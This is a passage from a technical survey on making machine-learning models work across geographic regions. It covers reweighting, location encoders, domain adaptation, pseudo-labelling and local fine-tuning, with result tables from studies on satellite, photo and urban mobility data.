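| ERM | 67.1% | 47.6% (0.86) | 0.78 | 0.45 (0.02) |
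| ERM + WRAP | 66.7% | 47.5% (0.55) | 0.77 | 0.44 (0.03) |
| IRM | 64.7% | 48.4% (1.34) | 0.77 | 0.41 (0.04) |
| IRM + SatCLIP | 65.2% | 50.6% (0.76) | 0.76 | 0.41 (0.04) |
| CORAL | 65.3% | 49.4% (0.73) | 0.76 | 0.39 (0.05) |
| CORAL + SatCLIP | 66.2% | 50.1% (0.98) | 0.78 | 0.44 (0.05) |
| D3G | 65.8% | 50.4% (0.92) | 0.76 | 0.37 (0.04) |
| D3G + WRAP | 66.1% | 53.8% (0.22) | 0.76 | 0.43 (0.03) |
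| DCP + WRAP | 66.9% | 51.8% (0.86) | 0.78 | 0.51 (0.04) |

D3G with coordinates gave the clearest gain, beating ERM by 6.2 points in the worst region of FMoW, about seven times the standard error of the difference. On PovertyMap, only DCP with coordinates beat ERM, and its gain of 0.06 could be due to chance. Appending the coordinates to the image features, as in ERM + WRAP, made no difference on either dataset.

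Crasto and Rolf then tested more encoders and more ways of using them. Their training loss is

task loss + α × region loss

where the region loss measures how well a single layer can predict the region from the encoded coordinates, and α is usually 0.2. They added two datasets. iNat-Biomes contains photographs of 8,142 species in 14 biomes, such as tundra and mangroves. YFCC contains Flickr photographs from urban and rural parts of the United States, in 100 classes. In the main comparison, the best worst-group score on every dataset came from a version with GeoCLIP, the encoder trained on Flickr photographs. In a further test on two of the datasets, a version with an encoder trained from scratch did slightly better on iNat-Biomes, with 71.8% in the worst biome.

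| Dataset | ERM, average / worst | Group DRO, average / worst | Best GeoCLIP method, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 67.1% / 47.6% (0.9) | 65.0% / 50.0% (1.2) | D3G: 66.6% / 55.8% (0.7) |
| PovertyMap | 0.78 / 0.45 (0.03) | 0.77 / 0.41 (0.04) | Rescaled features: 0.82 / 0.57 (0.03) |
| iNat-Biomes | 58.8% / 53.1% (0.5) | 58.5% / 51.5% (0.9) | Appended location: 73.6% / 71.1% (0.1) |
| YFCC | 50.7% / 48.1% (0.1) | 51.2% / 48.2% (0.1) | Appended location: 52.4% / 49.2% (0.0) |

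The gains over ERM on FMoW and iNat-Biomes are much larger than the variation between runs. The gain on YFCC is small but consistent, and the gain on PovertyMap is nearly three standard errors. However, the last column somewhat overstates the gains because it shows whichever of several methods did best on the test data.

The best method differed between datasets. Rescaling the features with GeoCLIP was best on PovertyMap, but on iNat-Biomes it scored 49.8% in the worst biome, below ERM. D3G was best on FMoW, but on PovertyMap it did no better than ERM. Crasto and Rolf leave explaining these differences to future work.

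Label shift may be part of the answer. When the final layer is linear, an appended location adds the same amount to a class's score for every image from that place. The model can use this to favour classes that are common there, but the location cannot change how image features affect the scores. This helps a lot with identifying species, because most live in only some parts of the world. Rescaling features or using separate heads can also change how the features affect the scores, which concept shift requires, but the model then has more parameters to learn. A developer still needs test labels from several regions to choose between these methods.

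### What the gains cost other regions

A small fall in the average can hide a larger loss in the data-rich regions, because the gain in the worst region offsets part of it. Neither of Crasto's papers gives a score for every region, but the averages allow an estimate. Africa supplies 12% of the FMoW test images. If it is the worst region for every model, the results of Crasto and Rolf imply these changes from ERM, in percentage points:

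| Method | Worst region | All images | Other regions (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | +2.4 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| D3G, region labels | +2.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| D3G, GeoCLIP, with region loss | +8.2 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| D3G, GeoCLIP, without region loss | +6.4 | +2.9 | +2.4 |

Group DRO is a poor choice here. It probably reduced performance in the other regions more than it improved it in Africa, and the improvement in Africa is within the variation between runs. D3G with GeoCLIP improved performance in Africa far more, with a smaller loss in the other regions.

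The version without the region loss looks better still, since it improved accuracy everywhere. Adding the region loss raised accuracy in the worst region by 1.8 points, which could be chance, and lowered the average by 3.4 points. On the other three datasets, it changed the worst-group score of the best GeoCLIP method by 0.4 points or less. A developer who uses GeoCLIP could reasonably leave out the region loss at first.

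### Comparisons with strong ordinary training

Some apparent gains disappear when the baseline is better. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) compares two versions of ordinary training (ERM) on nine datasets without a geographic focus. The stronger version had higher worst-group accuracy on seven, including one where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.6%. On FMoW, ordinary training gave a worst-region accuracy of 30.7% with the standard network that Jiang and colleagues used in 2026, and 47.6% with Crasto's large CLIP model. That 16.9-point difference is twice the largest gain from any location method, so a developer should try a better pretrained network before a new training objective.

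Jiang and colleagues gave every method the same standard network and trained each five times on FMoW. IRM and four other alternatives to ERM scored between 27.0% and 29.6% in the worst region, all below ERM, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Their own method, LADDER, has one classifier per training year, much as D3G has one head per region, and favours the years whose images resemble the unlabelled target images. Weighting all the classifiers equally gave 3.0 points of LADDER's 3.5-point gain in overall accuracy, so favouring similar years added only 0.5 points.

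Similarity mattered much more for wildlife photographs, where each classifier came from one of 64 camera locations. The table shows accuracy on new locations, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | All photographs | Average over locations |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.3% (5.5) | 33.3% (7.6) |
| Equal weights for all classifiers | 44.4% (1.0) | 34.1% (0.8) |
| LADDER | 61.7% (1.8) | 50.0% (0.8) |

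These gains across places clearly exceed the variation between runs. But LADDER's F1 score averaged over species, which counts rare species as much as common ones, was 11.6%, almost the same as ERM's 11.2%.

Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*, give further evidence for keeping information about place. They adapted a general image network to satellite images without using land-use labels. Their loss rewarded features that revealed an image's subregion and penalised those that revealed its year. A simple classifier on top of these features did better on FMoW than ordinary fine-tuning of the same network.

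### Effects on calibration

Changing the weights also changes what a model's probabilities mean. In the earlier example, a phrase is negative in 20% of city posts and 80% of small-town posts. Weighting the two groups equally would move the prediction from 26% to 50%. The error would fall from 54 to 30 points in the towns but rise from 6 to 30 in the cities, so the model would still be badly calibrated in both.

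Weighting examples by outcome also distorts the predicted probabilities. If positive cases count nine times as much as negative ones, a model will predict 50% for an event with a true probability of 10%. Dividing the predicted odds by nine corrects this if the model has learned the weighted probabilities. A large network on which the example weights no longer have an effect would need a different correction.

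Location inputs could improve calibration by letting the model learn how common each outcome is in each place, but neither Crasto nor Crasto and Rolf measured calibration. The higher accuracy they reported could come with better or worse probabilities.

The closest evidence concerns prediction sets, which list possible classes instead of giving one answer with a probability. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to size these sets so that they include the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests this on FMoW images, 69% of which come from Europe and the Americas. Sets sized using examples from those data-rich regions fell furthest short of the target in the worst region. The paper suggests this happens because the model fits the data-rich regions so well that small sets are enough there, but not elsewhere. A version designed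 to meet the target in every region did so, without making the sets much larger than the worst region required. This supports the claim that global models can be overconfident outside data-rich places, though the regions are continents rather than cities.

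## Adapting with unlabelled local data

Weights and location inputs change how a model learns from places that have labels. They don't use the unlabelled data that other places often have, such as satellite images, posts or records of taxi trips. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on both labelled data from one place (the source) and unlabelled data from another (the target). Most methods either train the model to represent data from the two places similarly or train it on its own predictions for the target.

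### Aligning features

If village images produce features that never occurred in training, a network's last layer has no sound basis for classifying them. Alignment methods train the network to produce similar features in both places, by minimising

loss on labelled source data + μ × distance between source and target features

where μ sets the strength of the alignment. The distance needs no labels, and the methods differ mainly in how they measure it.

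Moment matching trains a model so that its features have similar summary statistics across places. CORAL, one of the methods Crasto tested, uses the features' means and covariances. If a feature averages 0.6 over city images and 0.2 over village images, training pushes the two averages together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many nonlinear functions of the features, so it also detects differences that means and covariances miss.

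Adversarial alignment replaces the fixed statistics with a second classifier. The best-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), alternates between two steps:

1. Train the second classifier to tell source features from target features.
2. Adjust the feature layers so that they still predict the source labels but make the second classifier less accurate.

When the features match perfectly, the second classifier can only guess.

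Optimal transport, used earlier to measure the distance between countries, can also align features. Training then pulls the matched source and target examples together.

### The Ben-David bound

The usual justification for alignment is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h,

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

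The source error is the share of source cases that h gets wrong, which the source labels reveal.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of models of the same kind, between how often a pair disagrees in one place and how often it disagrees in the other. If some pair disagrees on 5% of city images and 25% of village images, D is at least 20 percentage points. Checking whether two models disagree requires no labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate D.

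λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model of that kind can achieve. It is small if one rule works well in both places. Nobody can estimate it without target labels.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher in the target than in the source, and in the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these errors gives the bound.

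In the earlier example of a phrase that is negative in 20% of city posts and 80% of small-town posts, D is zero because the posts look the same in both places. A model that calls none of them negative has an error of 20% in the cities and 80% in the towns. Calling all of them negative swaps the two errors, so they add up to 100% either way and λ is 100 points. Adding λ to the 20% city error gives a bound of 120%, which is useless because an error can't exceed 100%.

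Alignment lowers D but can raise λ, because λ now refers to models that use only the aligned features. If training removes a feature that differs between places but helps predict the outcome, λ may rise by more than D falls.

### When an outcome is more common in one place

Suppose that 30% of urban cases and 10% of rural cases are positive, and that the features match perfectly. Whatever the last layer does with them, it must call the same share of cases positive in both places. Call this share r. A classifier whose share of positive predictions is wrong by some amount must have at least that much error, so

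urban error ≥ |r − 30%| and rural error ≥ |r − 10%|

The two error rates add up to at least 20 points for every value of r.

| Share predicted positive | Minimum urban error | Minimum rural error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% |

A developer with only urban labels will tend towards the top row. There, the model can be perfect in the city while at least two-thirds of its positive predictions in rural areas are false. The alignment may have caused all of these errors, since the original inputs might have been good enough to classify every case correctly in both places. In the bound, D is zero but λ is at least 20 points. With more than two classes, this minimum is half the sum of the absolute differences in class frequencies.

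The true error can be much higher than this minimum. If half the cases are positive in both places, alignment might place the rural positives on top of the urban negatives. The features would then match perfectly, and every rural prediction would be wrong.

A small μ reduces the risk because it lets some difference between the places remain. A developer can also reweight the source cases to match the outcome frequencies in the target, but must first estimate those frequencies.

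### Self-training

Self-training does not force the features to match. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled source data.
2. Use it to predict the outcome for each unlabelled target case.
3. Keep the predictions above some level of confidence, such as 90%, and treat them as labels. These are pseudo-labels.
4. Train the model further on the pseudo-labels, usually together with the source data, and return to step 2.

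This can work if the target contains enough easy cases. A model that confidently recognises large village schools can learn from those images what village surroundings look like, which may help it recognise smaller schools.

Pseudo-labelling goes wrong when the model is confident but mistaken. Suppose 500 village images pass the threshold with an average confidence of 95%. About 25 of the pseudo-labels are wrong if the model is calibrated on these images, but 200 are wrong if its accuracy is only 60%. Training treats every pseudo-label as certain, so it pushes the model's confidence on these images towards 100%. Unless other images correct the mistakes, accuracy doesn't improve, so the 60% accurate model goes from 35 points overconfident to 40, and even the calibrated model becomes about 5 points overconfident. Similar images that the model had been less sure about may then pass the threshold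 with the same wrong label.

A confidence threshold can also change the mix of classes in the pseudo-labelled data. A model is often less confident on rare or unfamiliar classes, so few of their cases receive pseudo-labels, and further training makes the model predict those classes even less often.

### Results across countries and continents

Alignment and self-training did well on older benchmarks, many of which test whether a model trained on photographs can recognise sketches or cartoons, but adapting models to new places has proved harder.

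*Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* tests transfer from North America and Europe to Africa, Asia and South America on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects. It also tests transfer from North America to other continents on a cleaned part of Geo-YFCC. *GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) tests transfer between the United States and Asia for 205 kinds of scene and 600 kinds of object. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) adds unlabelled data to FMoW and seven other datasets.

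| Test | No adaptation | DANN | Best adaptation method | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street objects | 54.7% | 54.8% | 58.7% | 67.7% |
| Geo-YFCC objects | 42.9% | 42.6% | 45.2% | 56.8% |
| GeoNet scenes, US to Asia | 36.3% | 29.6% | 34.7% | 49.6% |
| GeoNet objects, US to Asia | 37.0% | 32.9% | 36.7% | 60.4% |
| FMoW, worst region | 34.8% | 34.6% | 37.8% | 58.7% |

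DANN did not clearly help in any of these tests. The best methods closed 31% of the gap to a model trained with target labels on Dollar Street, 17% on Geo-YFCC and 13% on FMoW. On GeoNet, all eight adaptation methods did worse than no adaptation, for both scenes and objects and in both directions of transfer.

Kalluri and colleagues used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, so poor tuning may explain some of the losses. Poor tuning is less likely to explain the results on the other datasets, because Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method on labelled validation data from outside the training distribution. Most methods still did no better than ordinary training. When they checked their code on a standard test with photographs and sketches, every method except CORAL beat ordinary training. Success on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a new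 country.

Differences in class frequencies explain part of the difficulty. Kalluri and colleagues split the joint distribution of images and labels into three factors:

P(x, y) = P × P(object | y) × P(y)

They then made a version of GeoNet with a similar number of images in each class, which largely removes differences in P(y). With this version, the drop in accuracy from the United States to Asia shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of those differences, because the balanced version also has about a quarter fewer classes.

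The remaining losses come from changes in how each class looks. In Dollar Street, most toothbrushes in the source photographs are in bathrooms, while those in the target photographs appear in more varied surroundings, such as walls and roofs. Brooms make up a larger share of the cleaning equipment in the target photographs. A method that aligns whole datasets has no information about which of these differences matter for the label.

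The more successful methods in the table used self-training. On Dollar Street and Geo-YFCC, the best method used only predictions with at least 90% confidence as pseudo-labels and balanced the classes among them. On FMoW, the best was Noisy Student, which trains a model fully on labelled data before producing any pseudo-labels, then replaces them only occasionally. FixMatch, which produces new pseudo-labels at every training step from the start, reached only 32.1% in the worst region. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating pseudo-labels often may be harmful, perhaps because the model learns from its own early mistakes.

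The FMoW result mostly concerns adaptation to later years. PovertyMap is a better test of new places because its target countries are not in the training data. Every adaptation method scored lower on PovertyMap than ordinary training, which had a worst-group correlation of 0.49. The correlation was 0.42 for Noisy Student, 0.36 for CORAL and 0.33 for DANN. The standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.06 to 0.11, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

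### Urban and rural districts in China

An adaptation method can raise average accuracy and still leave some places further behind. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Segmenting across places* using LoveDA, a set of 5,987 satellite images from nine urban and nine rural districts in Nanjing, Changzhou and Wuhan. They used the 12 districts with public labels, six urban and six rural. The models assigned every pixel to one of seven classes, such as building, road or forest.

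The table shows intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the seven classes, for one type of network with and without two self-training methods, CBST and IAST. For each class, IoU is the area that both the model and the labels assign to the class, divided by the area that either assigns to it, so a perfect map scores 1.

| Test | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Districts in the training data | 0.632 | 0.597 |
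| New districts, no adaptation | 0.364 | 0.486 |
| New districts, CBST | 0.374 | 0.523 |
| New districts, IAST | 0.376 | 0.493 |

The network did slightly better in rural areas than in urban ones within its training districts, but much worse in rural areas of new districts, even before adaptation. CBST helped the urban targets more and widened the urban-rural gap in the average score from 0.122 to 0.149. IAST narrowed it slightly, to 0.117, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that both methods widened it. For the worst class, however, both methods did widen the gap. That class's IoU in rural areas fell from 0.061 to 0.017 with CBST and to 0.030 with IAST.

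Zhang and colleagues point to greater differences among the rural districts to explain these results. They trained a classifier to tell source images from target images and converted its accuracy into a distance, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. The distance was 0.64 for rural images and 0.26 for urban ones. In one example, urban buildings had similar shapes and layouts in the source and target districts, but rural buildings did not, and the model missed most of the rural buildings in the target. A lack of rural examples is probably not the cause, since the labelled districts supply 2,244 rural images and 1,745 urban ones.

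Another of their experiments suggests that adaptation does not always favour cities. They adapted models from urban to rural areas and from rural to urban, using the same districts for both. CBST raised the rural score by 0.041 and the urban score by 0.032, while IAST raised them by 0.028 and 0.006. The main transfer test also had only two target districts of each kind, so the pattern there could reflect those particular districts.

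### Slum maps for three African cities

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Generalizable Slum Detection from Satellite Imagery with Mixture-of-Experts*. Their method, GRAM, marks slums on satellite images. They trained it on 12 cities in Africa, Asia and Latin America, then adapted it to Dar es Salaam, Kampala and Maputo without labels from those cities.

The network has layers that all cities share and a set of small sub-networks, or experts. It passes each part of an image through two experts, and learns a separate way of choosing them for each source city. The same image can therefore produce 12 predictions, one for each city's way of choosing. Adaptation to a new city has four steps:

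1. A separate classifier finds the source city that an image most resembles.
2. The network marks the slums using that city's choice of experts, which gives a pseudo-label.
3. The network repeats this with the choices of the other 11 cities and measures how far the results overlap with the pseudo-label.
4. Training continues on the half of the images with the most agreement.

The table shows the IoU, averaged over slum and non-slum land.

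| Model | Dar es Salaam | Kampala | Maputo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no adaptation | 0.681 | 0.716 | 0.800 |
| Network with experts, no adaptation | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| GRAM | 0.859 | 0.870 | 0.907 |

On average, the experts account for about 70% of the improvement over the ordinary network, and adaptation for the rest. Adaptation made almost no difference in Maputo. In Dar es Salaam, adaptation raised the IoU for the slum class from 0.659 to 0.752. The average over both classes understates this gain because most land is not slum and is easy to classify.

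Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing pseudo-labels in Dar es Salaam:

| Pseudo-labels used | IoU | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (no adaptation) | 0.806 | 0.876 |
| All | 0.818 | 0.878 |
| Those with high confidence | 0.463 | 0.514 |
| Those on which the experts agree | 0.859 | 0.931 |

Choosing by confidence made the model almost stop finding slums. Its average recall was close to 0.5, the score of a model that finds all of the non-slum land and none of the slums. Lee and colleagues blame overconfidence in the new city. Another possible reason is that the most confident predictions came mainly from images without slums, which would have taught the model that slums are rare. The confidence threshold that worked on Dollar Street was used with a step to balance the classes.

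Agreement between the experts is a better filter here because it tests whether a prediction stays the same when the model changes. The check is only partly independent, since the experts share most of the network and could all make the same mistake.

Better source data helped more than adaptation did. With the original slum maps as labels, an ordinary network scored 0.40 in Dar es Salaam. The score rose to 0.45 after geographers corrected the maps, which had not lined up with the satellite images. Adding pseudo-labels for unlabelled source images raised it to 0.68. The total gain of 0.28 is about five times what the network with experts gained from being adapted to Dar es Salaam.

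The three targets were also fairly favourable test cases. Four of the 12 source cities are African, and the classifier matched Dar es Salaam and Maputo with Cape Town, and Kampala with Nairobi. When Lee and colleagues used other source cities for Kampala, the average IoU was 0.784, against 0.868 with Nairobi. A target unlike any of the source cities might gain less. Lee and colleagues also used labels from Dar es Salaam to compare the effect of keeping different shares of the images, which a developer without local labels could not do.

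### Matching neighbourhoods between cities

Feature alignment has done better with data on movement within cities. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOT*, predicted the economic output (GDP), population and carbon emissions of neighbourhoods in Beijing, Xi'an and Chengdu from taxi trips. Each city has between 1,056 and 1,311 neighbourhoods, with no natural pairing between cities. Their method works as follows:

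1. Represent each neighbourhood by a list of 128 numbers, trained to predict where taxi trips from it go.
2. Match the neighbourhoods of the two cities by optimal transport. Each neighbourhood within a city has the same total weight, so a few popular ones cannot absorb all the matches.
3. Train the lists so that matched neighbourhoods become more alike and unmatched ones less so. A further penalty limits the distortion when the model maps a neighbourhood to the other city and back.
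4. Fit a linear model to the labels of the source city and apply it to the target.

The first three steps run together throughout training. The table gives the average absolute error in Beijing, with labels from Xi'an in every row but the last.

| Method | GDP | Population | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 264.3 | 981.1 | 288.4 |
| Adversarial alignment | 192.6 | 702.2 | 199.2 |
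| MMD | 183.3 | 588.3 | 165.7 |
| SCOT | 115.3 | 528.5 | 149.4 |
| Labels from Beijing, no alignment | 95.4 | 531.3 | 154.6 |

For population and carbon emissions in Beijing, SCOT did about as well with labels from Xi'an as a model with Beijing's own labels. It also had the lowest error for all three outcomes in transfers from Beijing to Xi'an and between Xi'an and Chengdu.

No alignment is a weak baseline here, so the large improvement over it is less impressive than it looks. The first step depends only on how the lists within a city relate to one another, so the same position in the list can mean different things in different cities. There is then little reason to expect a linear model from Xi'an to work in Beijing, and even crude alignment is likely to help. With photographs, a pretrained network already computes the same features everywhere, so alignment is less useful and can destroy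 useful differences.

Too much alignment also hurt SCOT, which did best with an alignment weight between 0.1 and 1 and made larger errors at 2 and above. Crude alignment also failed in some cases. Between Chengdu and Xi'an, adversarial alignment raised the error for population from 748 to 786.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the target error that resembles the Ben-David bound but has no λ, because it assumes that the same features imply the same outcome in both cities. With the settings in their experiments, the bound is too loose to distinguish a good match from a bad one, so the support for SCOT comes from its results. The results in the table are from large cities with tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded taxi trips, and a small town may have too few trips for the first step.

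### Training on more varied places instead

Since the experts in GRAM contributed more than the adaptation, a developer might get further by improving the source model. Several recent benchmarks support this. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, tested six detectors on satellite images from tropical, dry and temperate zones, without any adaptation. Training on two zones instead of one raised every detector's accuracy in every unseen zone. The most accurate detector's score in the temperate zone rose from 7.1 to 9.3 out of 100. Greater variety may not be the only reason for the gains, since two zones also supply more images than one.

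*CoDEx* (2025) compares the two approaches more directly. It trains an expert model for each place and a module that predicts which experts will be most reliable for a new image. Across four satellite datasets, this method did better than existing adaptation methods, even though those had the advantage of training on the unlabelled test images.

Further evidence supports trying a stronger pretrained network first. In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026) found that recent methods for generalising to new regions all did poorly, and that ordinary training combined with CLIP did better than even the most advanced of them.

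Some label information from the target region may help more than a large set of unlabelled images. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a method that combines weak labels with artificial images of the target region. The method beat unsupervised adaptation by 7–40% in detecting vehicles.

### Deciding whether to adapt

Unlabelled data are most useful when the target looks different from the source but the same features still imply the same outcomes, and when the source model already gets many target cases right. Both conditions probably held in GRAM's three cities. A developer can also use unlabelled data to decide how much weight to give each of several models without changing any of them, as LADDER does for wildlife photographs.

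Alignment is risky if the outcome may be more or less common in the target than in the source, which is hard to rule out without labels. If the source model is overconfident in the target, self-training is risky too. A quick check is to compare each class's share of the pseudo-labels with its share of all the model's predictions. If slums make up 15% of the predictions but only 2% of the pseudo-labels, training on those pseudo-labels will probably make the model miss more slums.

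A developer can test an adaptation method on the source data by hiding one region's labels, adapting to that region with fixed settings and scoring the result against the hidden labels. Repeating this for several regions shows how often the method makes predictions worse and which settings are safe. The comparison should include the best unadapted model. The test is still optimistic if the target differs from the source regions more than those regions differ from one another.

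Even a small labelled sample from the target can then show whether adaptation helped. Suppose both models classify the same 200 randomly chosen local cases, and only the adapted model is right in 28 of them while only the original is right in 12. Accuracy has risen by 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 14.

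## Adapting with a few local labels and data from similar places

A labelled local sample can train a model as well as test one. A developer who has such a sample can choose between four models:

1. The global model as it is.
2. A local model, trained only on the target's labels.
3. A fine-tuned global model, which starts from the global parameters and continues training on the target's labels.
4. A global model fine-tuned on the target's labels together with labelled data from similar places.

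A model cannot be tested fairly on the cases used to train it. When labels are few, cross-validation avoids this problem, as long as clustered cases, such as images from the same village, stay in the same fold.

### When a mixture beats both models

The earlier two-slope example shows when fine-tuning is worthwhile. Suppose that the global slope misses the true local slope by g, and that the noise variance is 1. The global model then has an excess error of g², and a local slope estimated from n cases has one of roughly 1/n. One way to fine-tune is to look for the slope b that minimises

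local squared errors + κ(b − global slope)²

where κ sets the strength of the pull towards the global model. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, the solution is about

b = (n × local estimate + κ × global slope) / (n + κ)

so the penalty has the same effect as κ extra cases that agree with the global model. The best value of κ is 1/g², which gives an excess error of g²/(1 + ng²). With ten local cases, the excess errors are:

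| Gap g between global and local slope | Global model | Local model | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| 1.35 (the original example) | 1.823 | 0.100 | 0.095 |

The mixture halves the error when the global and local models are about equally wrong. Otherwise it barely improves on the better of the two. A bad choice of κ can also make it worse than the local model alone. With a gap of 1.35 and κ = 10, the mixture's excess error is 0.48, nearly five times the local model's. Nobody knows g in advance, so the developer has to choose κ by cross-validation.

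Borrowed cases work similarly, but they pull the slope towards the neighbour's. Suppose a developer adds 90 cases from a neighbouring place to the ten local ones and weights them all equally. If the neighbour's slope differs from the local one by d, the excess error is about (0.9d)² + 0.01. This is lower than the local model's 0.10 only if d is less than about 0.33.

### Canopy height in a Mozambican reserve

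Rolf, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting local and global modeling with machine learning and satellite data*, compared the first three options on real data. They mapped tree height in the Karingani Game Reserve, an area of savanna in Mozambique. A drone with a laser scanner had measured the trees at 24 sites, most about 21 square kilometres. They trained models on 12 sites, tuned them on six and tested them on the other six. They did this with four different splits, so that every site was in the test set once.

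| Model | Used local labels | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained only on the reserve | Yes | 1.64 m |
| Larger network, random starting values | Yes | 1.94 m |
| Larger network, first trained on tree height worldwide | Yes | 1.98 m |
| Largest network, first trained on satellite images worldwide | Yes | 2.05 m |
| Best of four published global maps | No | 2.43 m |
| Worst of four published global maps | No | 4.51 m |

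Every model that used local labels beat every global map. Three of the four global maps did worse than a map that gives every pixel the reserve's average tree height. A lower worldwide error did not always mean a lower error in the reserve. The map with the 4.51-metre error there has a lower worldwide error than an older map whose error in the reserve was 3.09 metres.

Fine-tuning one of the networks behind the map on the reserve removed more than half of that 4.51-metre error (third row of the table). But the same kind of network did just as well when trained from random starting values, so the global training had added nothing measurable. The small network had no global training either, so its lead probably comes from its design. The study therefore shows that global training was unnecessary here, but provides little evidence that it was harmful.

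The reserve also had plenty of labels. Its 12 sites cover about 250 square kilometres, or 2.5 million pixels at the satellite images' ten-metre resolution. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the effective sample is much smaller, but few data-poor places have anything comparable. When Rolf and colleagues cut the training data to three sites, the small network's error rose by 0.25 metres on average, to about 1.89 metres, which is still slightly lower than the fine-tuned networks' error with all 12 sites. The drone survey took about a day per site, so three days of fieldwork reduced the error more than choosing between the global maps did.

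Some of the maps' error may come from their labels. Most of the training data came from a satellite laser that is unreliable for shrubs below three metres, while the drone measured the trees at a resolution of one metre. Even if a model learned to reproduce the satellite's measurements perfectly, its predictions would still differ from the drone's measurements.

The researchers fitted a straight line relating each map to local reference values calculated from the drone data, then used it to estimate the biomass at the 24 sites. One global map explained 52% of the variation between sites, the same as the small local network. Someone who only needs to compare sites might therefore keep a global map and fit a slope and an intercept.

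### Which parameters to freeze

Fine-tuning need not change the whole network. A developer can freeze the early layers, which means leaving their parameters as they are, and train only the later ones. Rolf and colleagues tried this with the larger network:

| Layers trained on the reserve | Parameters trained | Error, global start | Error, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 257 | 2.09 m | 2.21 m |
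| Last two | 203,265 | 1.97 m | 1.97 m |
| Last three | 406,273 | 1.98 m | 1.94 m |

In the last column, the frozen layers kept their random values. The globally trained features helped when only the last layer could adapt, because that layer could not change the features it received. When two layers could adapt, the network learned useful features from the local data, and the advantage disappeared.

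A town with a hundred labels has far too few to train two hundred thousand parameters, so global features should matter more there. Ma and colleagues found this pattern with their wildfire tweets, where freezing the text and mobility encoders gave better scores on every measure than training the whole model on the hand-labelled tweets. They attribute the difference to overfitting and instability in the fully trained version.

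With few labels, a cautious developer can start by retraining only the last layer, then unfreeze one more layer at a time for as long as the cross-validated error falls. Even the last layer may have too many parameters. If a text encoder produces 768 features and the model chooses among three classes, the last layer has 2,307 parameters. With 50 labels, the developer would need to pull these strongly towards their global values, as with κ above, or could adjust only the three intercepts.

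### Anchoring a model to a similar city

The strength of the pull can differ between parameters. Enaya, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TransGM*, did this with a model of commuting, which they transferred from Birmingham to Coventry, a smaller English city nearby. In the model, a neighbourhood attracts more commuters if it has more jobs and amenities, and fewer if it is further away. Each type of amenity k has a weight γₖ. When fitting the model to Coventry, they added the penalty

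λ Σₖ Ωₖ (γₖ − γₖ in Birmingham)², with Ωₖ = exp(−τΔₖ)

where λ and τ are constants. Δₖ measures how differently the two cities arrange amenity k around their jobs. For warehouses and industry the difference was only 0.003, so Ωₖ was 0.95 and the pull towards Birmingham was strong. For offices it was 0.497, and the pull was almost zero.

With a quarter of Coventry's data, the versions explained these shares of the variation in commuter flows:

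| Version | R² |
|---|---|
| Coventry's data only | 0.472 |
| Started from Birmingham's parameters, no penalty | 0.529 |
| Same pull for every amenity | 0.516 |
| Pull adjusted to similarity | 0.547 |

Starting from Birmingham clearly helped. The evidence for adjusting the pull is weaker, because it comes from one pair of cities and the gain over plain fine-tuning is small. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.876 and the adjusted version 0.875 on a second measure, the overlap between predicted and real flows.

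The adapted model's weights also give a misleading picture of Coventry. A model trained on Coventry alone gave essential services a weight of only 0.022, while culture and transport had the largest weights. The adapted model gave essential services more than 0.41, close to Birmingham's 0.394. The penalty can't explain this, since Ωₖ for essential services was 0.003. The fitting procedure may have started at Birmingham's value and stayed near it because moving away barely improved the fit. As Enaya and colleagues acknowledge, the model reproduces Birmingham's priorities, so a planner should not read its weights as facts about Coventry, even though it predicts flows there better.

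### Does training on other cities help?

In *UrbanVerse*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on one city struggle when data are scarce. Their model describes each neighbourhood by the shops, services and other points of interest in it and in the cells around it, then predicts outcomes such as population. They tested it and seven older models on Staten Island, a less densely built part of New York. The models learned to describe neighbourhoods from Chicago and San Francisco data in one test, and from Staten Island data alone in the other. In the second test, most of the older models did poorly, with R² for population ranging from 0.02 to 0.41.

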